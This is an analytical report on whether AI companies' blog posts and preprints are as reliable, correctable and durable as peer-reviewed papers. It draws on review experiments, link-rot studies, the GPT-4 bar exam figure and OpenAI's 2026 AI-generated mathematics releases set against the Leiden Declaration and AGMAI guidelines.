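These cases all come from one journal, which receives some of the most ambitious papers in science. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, tested its own reviewing on a much larger scale in 2021, when it gave 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers. It estimates that about half of the list of accepted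 papers would change if the conference repeated the process.

A disagreement rate of 23% can change about half of the list of accepted papers because the conference rejects most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers. If they disagree about 23, then the first committee alone accepts 11 or 12, the second alone accepts about as many, and both accept just 13 or 14. If both had picked 25 papers at random, they would have agreed on accepting about six, so the reviewers did much better than chance. They also agreed on rejecting more than 60.

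In 2014, when the conference was much smaller, its organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two committees and found about the same inconsistency. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) re-examines that experiment and concludes that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

A company's paper may be sound even if NeurIPS rejects it, and many accepted papers would have been rejected by other reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues think a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary. One committee's decision is therefore not enough reason to treat a conference paper as reliable and a preprint as unreliable.

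The experiments measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two committees can accept the same paper while both missing the same error. NeurIPS reviewers also don't officially know who wrote a paper, so the results can't show whether reviewers who do know are easier on a famous company. Finally, the reviewers judged full papers, whereas a company blog post may leave out so much that reviewers would have nothing to assess.

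### How much papers change

Another way to measure the effect of peer review is to compare preprints with the versions that journals later publish. Brierley and colleagues did this in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (2022) for biology and medicine preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract had changed in 17% of the COVID-19 papers and 7% of the others, but most of these changes did not alter the main message.

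*Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro et al., 2020) checked whether 56 preprints and their published versions reported basic information, such as how the researchers chose their sample and which statistical tests they ran. The published versions reported about five percentage points more of the required items, which would be two more items on a list of 40.

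Both studies suggest that peer review usually makes a decent paper slightly more complete. They probably understate the value of peer review, because they include only preprints that journals accepted and so omit any badly flawed papers that referees kept out. Authors who expect referees may also write more careful preprints, and a company that never intends to submit its work has less reason to do that.

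Neither study covers AI companies, and their results apply better to some company publications than to others. A preprint by Google researchers that is already headed for a conference probably resembles the papers in these studies. An announcement that gives benchmark scores without describing the method does not, because the company would have to write most of the paper before a referee could review it. R1 falls in between. The January preprint explained the training method well enough for others to try it, and its main claim survived review, but the published version added far more about data and safety than the small changes found in these studies would suggest.

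### What referees catch and what they miss

Peer reviewers often miss errors, even ones that are visible in the text. Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). The average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper. Three reviewers together would probably find fewer than six, even if they worked independently. Reviewers most often caught a well-known fault, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

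These reviewers were reading ordinary medical trials, and a specialist might do better on a proof or worse on a 200-page supplement. But the experiment shows that referees can miss a mistake even when they have everything they need to find it. They are less able to find one when the evidence is in code, data or a model that the company hasn't shared.

The table applies this to some of the company announcements from 2025 and 2026. The judgements are estimates, since nobody can go back and publish these announcements in a journal instead.

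| Fault | Would a referee have caught it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sphere-packing paper used a published argument without crediting it | Probably, if the editor had chosen a specialist in sphere packing |
| OpenAI announced that ten problems had seen no progress for a decade | Probably in the paper, but referees don't review the press release |
| OpenAI did not explain how its model produced the October proofs | Yes at a machine learning conference, but a mathematics journal might not have asked |
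| One of the October papers contained a sign error | Possibly, if the referee had checked that step |
| Some Lean code proved a different theorem from the paper's main result | Only if the referee had read the code |
| Companies did not show how far their training data overlapped with their tests | A referee could have asked for an explanation, but could not have searched the data |
| Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a security incident | No, because only Anthropic had the transcripts |

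Critics of blogs are therefore most convincing when they complain about missing citations, inflated claims and thin descriptions of methods. A specialist can see these faults in the manuscript, and the authors can usually fix them in a few weeks. OpenAI's August results would very likely have caused less anger if a referee had read them first.

The argument for journal review is much weaker for benchmark scores and safety claims, because referees would see only the same summary as everyone else. An editor can address this by refusing to accept a paper until the referees have tried the code. Nature could have required this for the AlphaFold 3 paper, while the company still wanted it published, but did not.

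## Can a blog post be corrected, preserved and cited like a paper?

When OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs, it announced the withdrawal within a day in a public file stored beside the papers. According to Retraction Watch, the entry described the error and how it affected each paper. The company reworded its summer announcement of ten results by editing a page on its website. A web page shows only its latest text unless the owner adds a note, so later readers will be able to reconstruct the first correction much more easily than the second.

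### Who can see that something has changed?

| Where the finding appeared | What happens to the original text | What a later reader sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | It stays online, with a mark if the editor retracts it | A dated notice linked to the paper | The editor |
| arXiv | Every version stays online | Numbered, dated versions | Usually the authors |
| Public code repository | It stays in the history unless the owner erases it | A dated record of each change | The repository's owner |
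| Company web page | The company can overwrite or delete it | Often only the newest text | The company |

Journals have the most formal system for corrections and retractions. They attach a notice to the version of record, and databases such as PubMed warn readers who look up a retracted paper.

Journal corrections can take years. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted papers, mostly in biomedicine, and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. Nature's addendum to Google's chip design paper took more than three years. Editors also leave many known faults uncorrected. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, examined papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and found that journals had corrected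 only 21.5% of those that deserved a notice.

On arXiv, authors can replace a paper whenever they like, but earlier versions remain available. To withdraw a paper, they add a new version announcing the withdrawal. arXiv doesn't investigate disputes about whether a result is right, so a paper can stay up unchanged after specialists have refuted it.

A GitHub repository records which lines changed, when, and which account changed them, whereas a journal reader usually sees only the finished paper and any correction or retraction notices. But the repository's owner can delete it or rewrite its history, and then only people with earlier copies could prove what it used to contain.

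Companies can also correct a web page openly. In early 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof's ten research problems, which test whether AI can write proofs that experts accept. The dig.watch article *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct but acknowledged that one it had been confident about was wrong, so readers could see both the old judgement and the new one.

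Deleting a false claim stops it from misleading new readers, but anyone who follows a link from an old news article finds neither the claim nor the correction. After mathematicians objected to the claim that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted his post and the company's researchers deleted or revised theirs, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Social media posts often disappear anyway. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 and found that 18% were no longer public by mid-June.

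Some publishers combine peer review with numbered versions like arXiv's. *How versioning supports transparent research on Gates Open Research* (Nash, 2026) describes a platform where authors post updated versions as their work develops or in response to reviewers. A company could do something similar on its own site by dating each version of a post and keeping the old ones.

### How long do web pages last?

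A link in a paper can fail through link rot, where the page disappears, or content drift, where the page's content changes. Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) found in *Scholarly Context Not Found* that at least one of these problems affected one in five scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. Among articles that cited any ordinary web page, such as a blog or project site, seven in ten were affected. The researchers' summary (LSE, 2015) gives separate figures for link rot.

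Other researchers have measured how long code lasts. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) covers the code and data that accompany papers. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) tested the original download locations of every program in Guix, a large software collection.

| What the researchers checked | Share missing | Source |
|---|---|---|
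| Web pages from 2013, ten years later | 38% | Pew Research Center |
| Web pages from 2021, two years later | About 20% | Pew Research Center |
| Articles from 2012 with link rot | 13% on arXiv, 14% in PubMed Central, 22% from Elsevier | LSE |
| Code and data for papers from 2017 | 29.8% | *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* |
| Code and data for papers from 2022 | 4.8% | *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* |
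| Guix source code after one year | 3.6% missing or altered | *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* |
| Guix source code after five years | 8.5% missing or altered | *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* |

Links die more often on some hosts than on others. In the software engineering study, 6.4% of links to GitHub had died, compared with 11.8% of links to personal homepages and 32.6% of links to temporary file-sharing drives. Researchers now depend heavily on GitHub, and by 2021 one in five arXiv papers linked to it, according to *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025).

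Content drift is harder to measure, because someone has to establish what the page contained when the author cited it. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, searched 19 web archives for copies saved just before and just after each paper's publication. If the two copies matched, the researchers assumed the author had seen the same text, and they compared it with the live page. They found suitable copies for only about 30% of the links. More than three-quarters of those links led to text that had since changed.

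Drift may be a greater danger than dead links for a company's announcement. A dead link gives an error message, but a reader who opens an edited page has no way to tell that it once made a different claim. These studies sampled the web broadly, and AI companies probably keep their research posts online longer than most site owners do, because they want customers and recruits to find them. But they also redesign their websites, and OpenAI has moved its 2019 post on GPT-2 to a new address, so links in older papers work only while the company redirects them.

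Journal papers are better protected than blog posts, at least in principle. Each normally has a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher can point to a new address if the paper moves, and many publishers deposit copies with outside archives. But Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, examined more than seven million works with DOIs and found no archived copy for about 28%. According to a researcher's report in Information Today, 37% of the DOIs in a sample of recent articles were broken, compared with 36% of ordinary links. The 37% figure is doubtful because the account gives a sample size of 2,500 articles but describes 100 from each of ten years, which makes 1,000.

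Companies promise much less than archives do. In its October post, OpenAI said the repository had procedures for revising and citing the papers, and that it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. OpenAI did not say how long it would keep the files. A company can easily have a paper preserved independently by also posting it on arXiv or bioRxiv, as Anthropic did with its enzyme preprint. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive, copies public code repositories.

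Authors who cite a company page can help readers find the version they cited, even if the page later changes. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes a method called Robust Links, in which the author archives the page when citing it and adds information that lets readers open either the live page or the saved copy. Citing a GitHub repository can be more exact, because GitHub gives every saved state of the files its own identifier. If a source has no such identifier, giving a date helps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website lists the papers as of 7 October 2026, but its links lead to OpenAI's own copies, which the company can still revise.

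### Preprints that cite preprints

Suppose a company reports in a preprint that a new training method cuts a model's errors by a fifth. A second group adopts the method and cites the company's figure, and a third group cites both papers as evidence that the method works. The third paper appears to have two sources, but only the company has measured the effect. If the company happened to pick a favourable test, both later papers repeat its mistake.

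Unreviewed reports are among the most cited works in AI. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen2.5 models, an arXiv preprint, has more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar. Many of these citations are harmless, because researchers often cite a report just to identify the model they used. Someone who downloads Qwen2.5 and runs new tests on it doesn't depend on Alibaba's benchmark scores. The risk is greater when a later paper relies on a company's claim that outside researchers can't test, such as how the company filtered its training data.

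OpenAI could trace the effects of its sign error quickly because all three papers were in the same repository. Usually, though, nobody notifies researchers who have cited a faulty paper, and formal retraction does little to solve this. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction.

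### Preprints in American policymaking

When a US federal agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them. Agencies also request information before they propose anything. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments from 40 such consultations related to AI. They used language models to help extract and classify the sources cited, then checked whether each research article had passed peer review by the date of the comment.

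Preprints made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research articles. Many commenters cited the same works, so these citations covered 921 distinct preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. An earlier estimate of this share for computer science preprints was as high as 66%. Tran and colleagues think their figure is lower mainly because many of the preprints are recent and have had less time to be published.

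They use peer review to measure how early in its life a piece of research reaches policymakers, and explicitly decline to treat it as a measure of quality. This is sensible for AI, where researchers routinely share work as preprints and an unreviewed paper may just be new. The same preprint could count as unreviewed in a comment sent in March and as reviewed in one sent in June, even if its authors had changed nothing important. Some of the remaining 56.5% may still be waiting for a decision, and some authors may never have submitted theirs, so the figure is not a count of papers that failed review.

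Preprints are also free to read, which suits commenters without journal subscriptions. Their share of research citations ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups. However, the differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for comment length and individual organisations' habits.

Companies differed more from universities in how they cited their own research. Of companies' 117 citations to their own papers, 64% were to preprints, compared with 39% of universities' 462, most of which were to reviewed work. The researchers present this as exploratory, and the sample of company citations is small, but the result fits the industry's habit of posting papers without waiting for a journal.

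The study can't show how often company blog posts reach regulators. Businesses cited roughly six times as many websites as research articles. The websites could include company posts and technical reports, but the researchers don't know what most of the pages contained or whether the citations influenced any rule. Preprints have also become common in finished policy documents. A separate study by Suh and Byrne, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that preprints' share of citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

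### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 shows how widely an unchecked figure can spread. In its blog post of 14 March 2023, the company said that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets around the world repeated the figure. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a preprint by Katz and colleagues, reported a similar score almost immediately. At the end of the year, Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned in his annual report on the federal courts that AI could apparently pass the bar exam.

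Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined GPT-4's reported top 10% ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The ranking was about right compared with people who took the February exam in Illinois. But many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than average. Martínez estimated how GPT-4's reported score would rank in other groups.

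| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| All July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score was in the 48th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers, slightly below the middle. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded, which affects the score itself. Roberts had repeated only the claim that AI could pass, and the reported score of 298 out of 400 was comfortably above the pass mark. People who used the ranking to argue that GPT-4 was better than most lawyers relied on a comparison with the wrong group.

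Martínez circulated his analysis as a working paper in 2023, and the journal Artificial Intelligence and Law published it in March 2024, a year after OpenAI's post. Publishing without waiting for a journal therefore got both the claim and the correction to readers sooner. If the ranking had appeared in a journal, he could have asked the editor to attach a notice. Because it appeared in a company's launch post, only OpenAI could attach one, and people who had already repeated the figure would have to come across his paper themselves.

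## What publication rules have researchers proposed, and do companies follow them?

Mathematicians wrote the Leiden Declaration in June 2026 and a list of guidelines for AI companies that September. Both contain rules directly relevant to company announcements. OpenAI consulted the group that wrote the guidelines before publishing its October proofs. It followed some of the advice but kept testing unreleased models on famous open problems, which the group had asked companies to stop doing.

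### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* and released it on 2 June 2026. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said they debated every point and published only once everyone agreed, according to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*.

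The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed the text. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

The working group lists company announcements as one of five threats to mathematics. It objects that companies publicise results through press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, on "market timelines" that leave other mathematicians no time to evaluate the results first. It says the coverage then exaggerates what the software did and undervalues the people whose work made it possible. Two months later, mathematicians made much the same complaints about OpenAI's August results.

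The group therefore asks mathematical organisations to demand that results keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It writes that blog posts can play a supporting role but "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny".

It asks less of the companies themselves, because mathematicians have no part in corporate decisions. It calls on mathematicians and companies that work together to meet at least the standards it sets for everyone else, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. Those standards include searching for the sources of an AI system's ideas, stating in the paper when a satisfactory attribution isn't possible, and disclosing the software and computing power behind a result. The group also holds that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof.

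One of these standards conflicts with how OpenAI publishes. The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans, but OpenAI argued in August that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. Readers need to know where a proof came from, and they need someone to answer for its mistakes. A company could meet both needs by describing the model's role and naming the employee who takes responsibility for the paper.

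In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman calls the declaration essentially an affirmation of long-established norms, and thinks it protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. This is a fair criticism of the demand for peer-reviewed venues, because mathematicians value reliable proofs and the proof checker Lean can help supply those without a journal. It is weaker against the passages on credit, since no program checks whether a paper cites the right people.

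### The advisory group

On 21 September OpenAI announced that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company says these results led to internal discussions about how best to tell mathematicians. It had reason to be careful, because earlier that month 24 Fields Medal winners had written a letter objecting to its methods, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026).

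OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, as well as Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the IMU, who wrote its statement endorsing the Leiden Declaration. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models matter to mathematics. Its members are unpaid and have no power over companies' decisions.

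Some mathematicians suspected that OpenAI controlled the group. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replied that only the nine members take part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The members have since publicly criticised OpenAI.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, draws on the group's survey of more than 600 people about how companies should release mathematical results. In the opening paragraph, AGMAI asks companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that outsiders can't use. The rest of the paper advises companies that continue this testing.

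If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants it to go through the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. The group wrote new rules for papers that nobody understands yet. This was a large concession less than four months after the Leiden Declaration, which assumes that every paper has human authors who answer for its correctness. But by September OpenAI had more than 100 results waiting, and refusing to discuss them would not have changed that.

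The group also insists that certain jobs be done by the companies "rather than left to mathematicians afterwards". Companies should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model reached those ideas independently. They should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.

### Checking the October release

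OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after the guidelines appeared. In a post that Marcus reproduces, the company said it had consulted the group and used its advice. The table compares the release with the main recommendations.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Reported on an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems | No |
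| Release results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after saying it had more than 100 | Mostly |
| Find and cite the papers where the ideas first appeared | Cited earlier work, but mathematicians complained of poor attribution | Disputed |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, which records changes | Only the record of changes |
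| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Left the model unnamed, gave an average for computing, and published prompts and summaries for ten results | Mostly not |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly which ones are formalised | Formalised about 42%, with some misleading labels | Partly |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the approximate number of problems tried | Partly |
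| Pay for work on understanding the results, through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Too early to tell |

TechCrunch made a similar comparison and concluded that OpenAI had fallen short, especially on human understanding, according to Сизов's *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article. AGMAI left the verdict to the mathematical community and did not respond when TechCrunch asked for a fuller assessment.

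A week is very little time to formalise hundreds of proofs or rewrite them as readable papers, so OpenAI has a partial excuse on those points. It could have published later, but the group had also asked for speed. The guidelines allow for this conflict: a company may publish an unformalised proof if formalising it would cause an unacceptable delay, provided it states the paper's status clearly.

OpenAI did not always do that. By its own count, it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. If the 300 include the 38 or so manuscripts whose Lean code Buzzard found to state a different theorem, the true share is about 36%.

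The company already had the missing prompts, so lack of time doesn't explain their absence. The ten published examples may give a fair idea of the routine results, but not of the quasi-Riemann proof.

OpenAI could also have kept its own repository and put a copy of each manuscript on Zenodo, a free, independent public archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. The Leiden group got a permanent identifier for its declaration by depositing it there.

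The guidelines apply to other companies too, and Anthropic followed them unevenly when it released the Riemann proof in November. It did better on formalisation than OpenAI had in its October release, but the short note that came with the proof was far from a conventional paper with a friendly introduction.

### Should companies leave open problems alone?

If companies granted AGMAI's first request, they would have far fewer results to release, and most of the other recommendations would hardly be needed. Matteo Capucci, a mathematician who posts on Mastodon, was pleased that the group began with it. Capucci (2026) noted the group's view that the testing has a "high negative externality", meaning that it harms people who had no say in it, and that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible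 release of AI-generated mathematics»*, also stresses equal access, as a way to stop science from dividing into ranks.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, makes the opposing case in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, but thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He sees the goal as enlarging public knowledge, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

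Juhász is right that an unsolved problem has little value in itself. A patient or an engineer who benefits from a theorem doesn't care who proved it. But his argument doesn't answer the complaint about access. Suppose OpenAI had lent its model to a hundred mathematics departments before trying the 4,000 problems itself. People there would probably have solved many of the same problems within months, and they would have chosen the problems, known the earlier work and been able to explain the answers to colleagues. OpenAI would have given up some publicity, paid for the computing and taken the risk of letting outsiders use a model it hadn't finished testing.

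Stopping would also have slowed OpenAI's efforts to find out what its model could do, which Sam Altman gave as a reason for the mathematics programme. OpenAI did not stop, and its models found the most important of its next results on 18 October, 19 days after the group's request.

### Three results as "raw research data"

OpenAI announced that result and two others on 26 October. After the complaints about its earlier releases, it tried a different approach, explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups of researchers to understand them.

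The first result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A circular ripple running inwards on a pond can pile up into a peak at the centre, but only for an instant. Roughly, the conjecture is that such peaks are so brief that a wave averaged over a short time is much smoother than it can be at its worst moment. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still be as spread out, in a precise sense, as the space around it. The proof for three dimensions came only in 2025.

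The second result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists use to show that certain problems have no fast solution. It concerns puzzles in which you set n switches on or off so as to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, but the hypothesis was that there is a limit to this:

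```
There is a number c > 1 such that every method
needs at least cⁿ steps on some puzzles with n switches.
```

Because the hypothesis is false, some method eventually beats cⁿ as the puzzles get larger, however close to 1 you choose c. The puzzles can still be hard in practice, because the method may only win on puzzles far bigger than anyone will ever need to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this also doesn't establish that P equals NP, a much stronger claim about fast solutions.

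The third result concerns quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds protons together. Physicists have used the theory successfully for half a century without a proof that its equations describe a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI announced that its models had found such a proof.

OpenAI says the outside experts advised a different release strategy for each result. In practice, the main difference was that it published two and held back one.

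| Result | What OpenAI released on 26 October |
|---|---|
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | The manuscript and a Lean proof, which its models had finished on 19 October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | The manuscript and a Lean proof |
| Quantum chromodynamics | An announcement without the details |

For the first two results, this was a clear improvement on 6 October. Three discoveries are far easier to absorb than 372, both of the published proofs came with Lean code, and before the public heard about them, specialists had agreed to organise the reading. Reading still took time, however. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that by 7 November Anthropic also had a disproof of the hypothesis, and experts had not yet given their verdict on either disproof.

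AGMAI objected to the delay in releasing the third result, but the experts OpenAI had consulted recommended it. OpenAI could follow whichever advice it preferred, so consulting outsiders did little to limit its choices.

OpenAI picked the shepherds, which also fits awkwardly with one of AGMAI's main principles, that efforts to understand AI-generated results should be "organic and community led" and not directed by the companies. If a shepherd's group reads a manuscript weeks before anyone else, its members can write the first papers that build on it before a doctoral student elsewhere knows the work exists. OpenAI could avoid this by giving everybody the manuscript on the same day and still letting the shepherds organise the reading.

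The label "raw research data" is honest in one respect, because it doesn't imply that anyone has understood the proofs. It also suits the company by lowering expectations, since readers don't expect raw data to come with a clear introduction or full citations, the two jobs that AGMAI said companies should not leave to mathematicians. Ten days after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after the company's first advances.

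### Rules that already work elsewhere

Geneticists have faced a similar question about raw data. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed in Bermuda to put new DNA sequences into public databases within 24 hours, long before anyone had analysed them. A 2003 agreement asked other scientists to let the laboratories that produced the data publish the first large analysis. By the Bermuda standard, OpenAI would have published its quantum chromodynamics manuscript at once, in a database it didn't control. The genome laboratories had a strong incentive to comply because the public agencies and charities that paid for the sequencing backed the rule, whereas OpenAI pays for its own mathematics research.

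Medicine has a precedent for disclosing failed attempts. Drug companies used to publish their successful trials and say little about the others. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish a trial only if its organisers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in 2005, and the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73% between May and October of that year.

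An AI company could register its attempts in the same way, by listing the problems and the computing budget before a model starts work. Outsiders could then calculate the success rate and see whether the company had quietly dropped the hard cases. A public list might start a race like the one over Navier–Stokes, but the company could deposit a sealed, dated copy with an archive and open it when it announces the results.

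Journal editors could require drug companies to register their trials because the companies wanted to publish in journals that doctors trust. Companies that sell AI models depend on journals much less. A mathematics journal could require anyone who submits an AI-generated proof to list the failed attempts, but OpenAI could choose not to submit its proofs to the journal.

Existing rules on authorship may discourage companies from using independent servers. Since 2023, arXiv has held that a program can't be an author and that the people who sign a paper are responsible for all of its contents, however they were produced. To post a proof there that nobody at OpenAI fully understands, somebody at the company would have to accept responsibility for it. The Leiden group would approve of this rule, but it makes AGMAI's request for an independent repository harder to meet on arXiv, the server mathematicians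 use most.

### What others can do without the companies

Many of the proposals don't depend on a company's goodwill.

| Proposal | Does a company have to agree? | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing closed models on open problems, or share the models | Yes | Nobody, short of legislation |
| Publish prompts, costs and failed attempts | Yes | Journals, but only for papers that companies submit |
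| Publish each result to everyone at once | Yes | Shepherds, by making it a condition of their help |
| Keep an independent copy | No, once the files are public and the licence allows copying | Archives and libraries |
| Formalise and explain published proofs | No | Mathematicians, if someone pays for the time |
| Reward people who do that work | No | Universities and funders |
| Find out who did the earlier work before reporting a discovery | No | Journalists |

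Universities have the most room to act. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out their recommendations. They want departments to judge candidates differently, because the value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. A young mathematician who spends six months making an OpenAI manuscript readable has no new theorem to show a hiring committee. A department could decide this year to count that work, and the mathematicians urge departments to adopt whichever recommendations they can immediately.

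Summit participants also called for connected, curated repositories and for new publication formats that can accommodate databases, interactive work and exposition. They acknowledged that some of the changes may temporarily increase the burden on academic staff. They left publication in general for a possible later meeting, so the report gives less guidance on how companies should announce results.

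Journalists could act even sooner. Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026), an Engadget article, reported in its summary that OpenAI had "released new results for math and physics problems", although nobody outside the company could yet read the physics. A reporter who asked for the manuscript would have discovered this in a few minutes. Asking a specialist whose work a proof relies on would take longer, but the first day's headlines about Navier–Stokes might then have mentioned Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to help with such questions and advises policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

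Mathematicians also have some influence over OpenAI because it evidently wants their approval. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) described the October release as partly an attempt to win them back, and the shepherds' work helps the company as well as mathematics. Experts could refuse to help unless OpenAI publishes the manuscript to everyone on the same day, with its prompts and a list of what the model failed to solve. OpenAI could look for more accommodating experts, but few people are qualified to read a proof about quantum chromodynamics.
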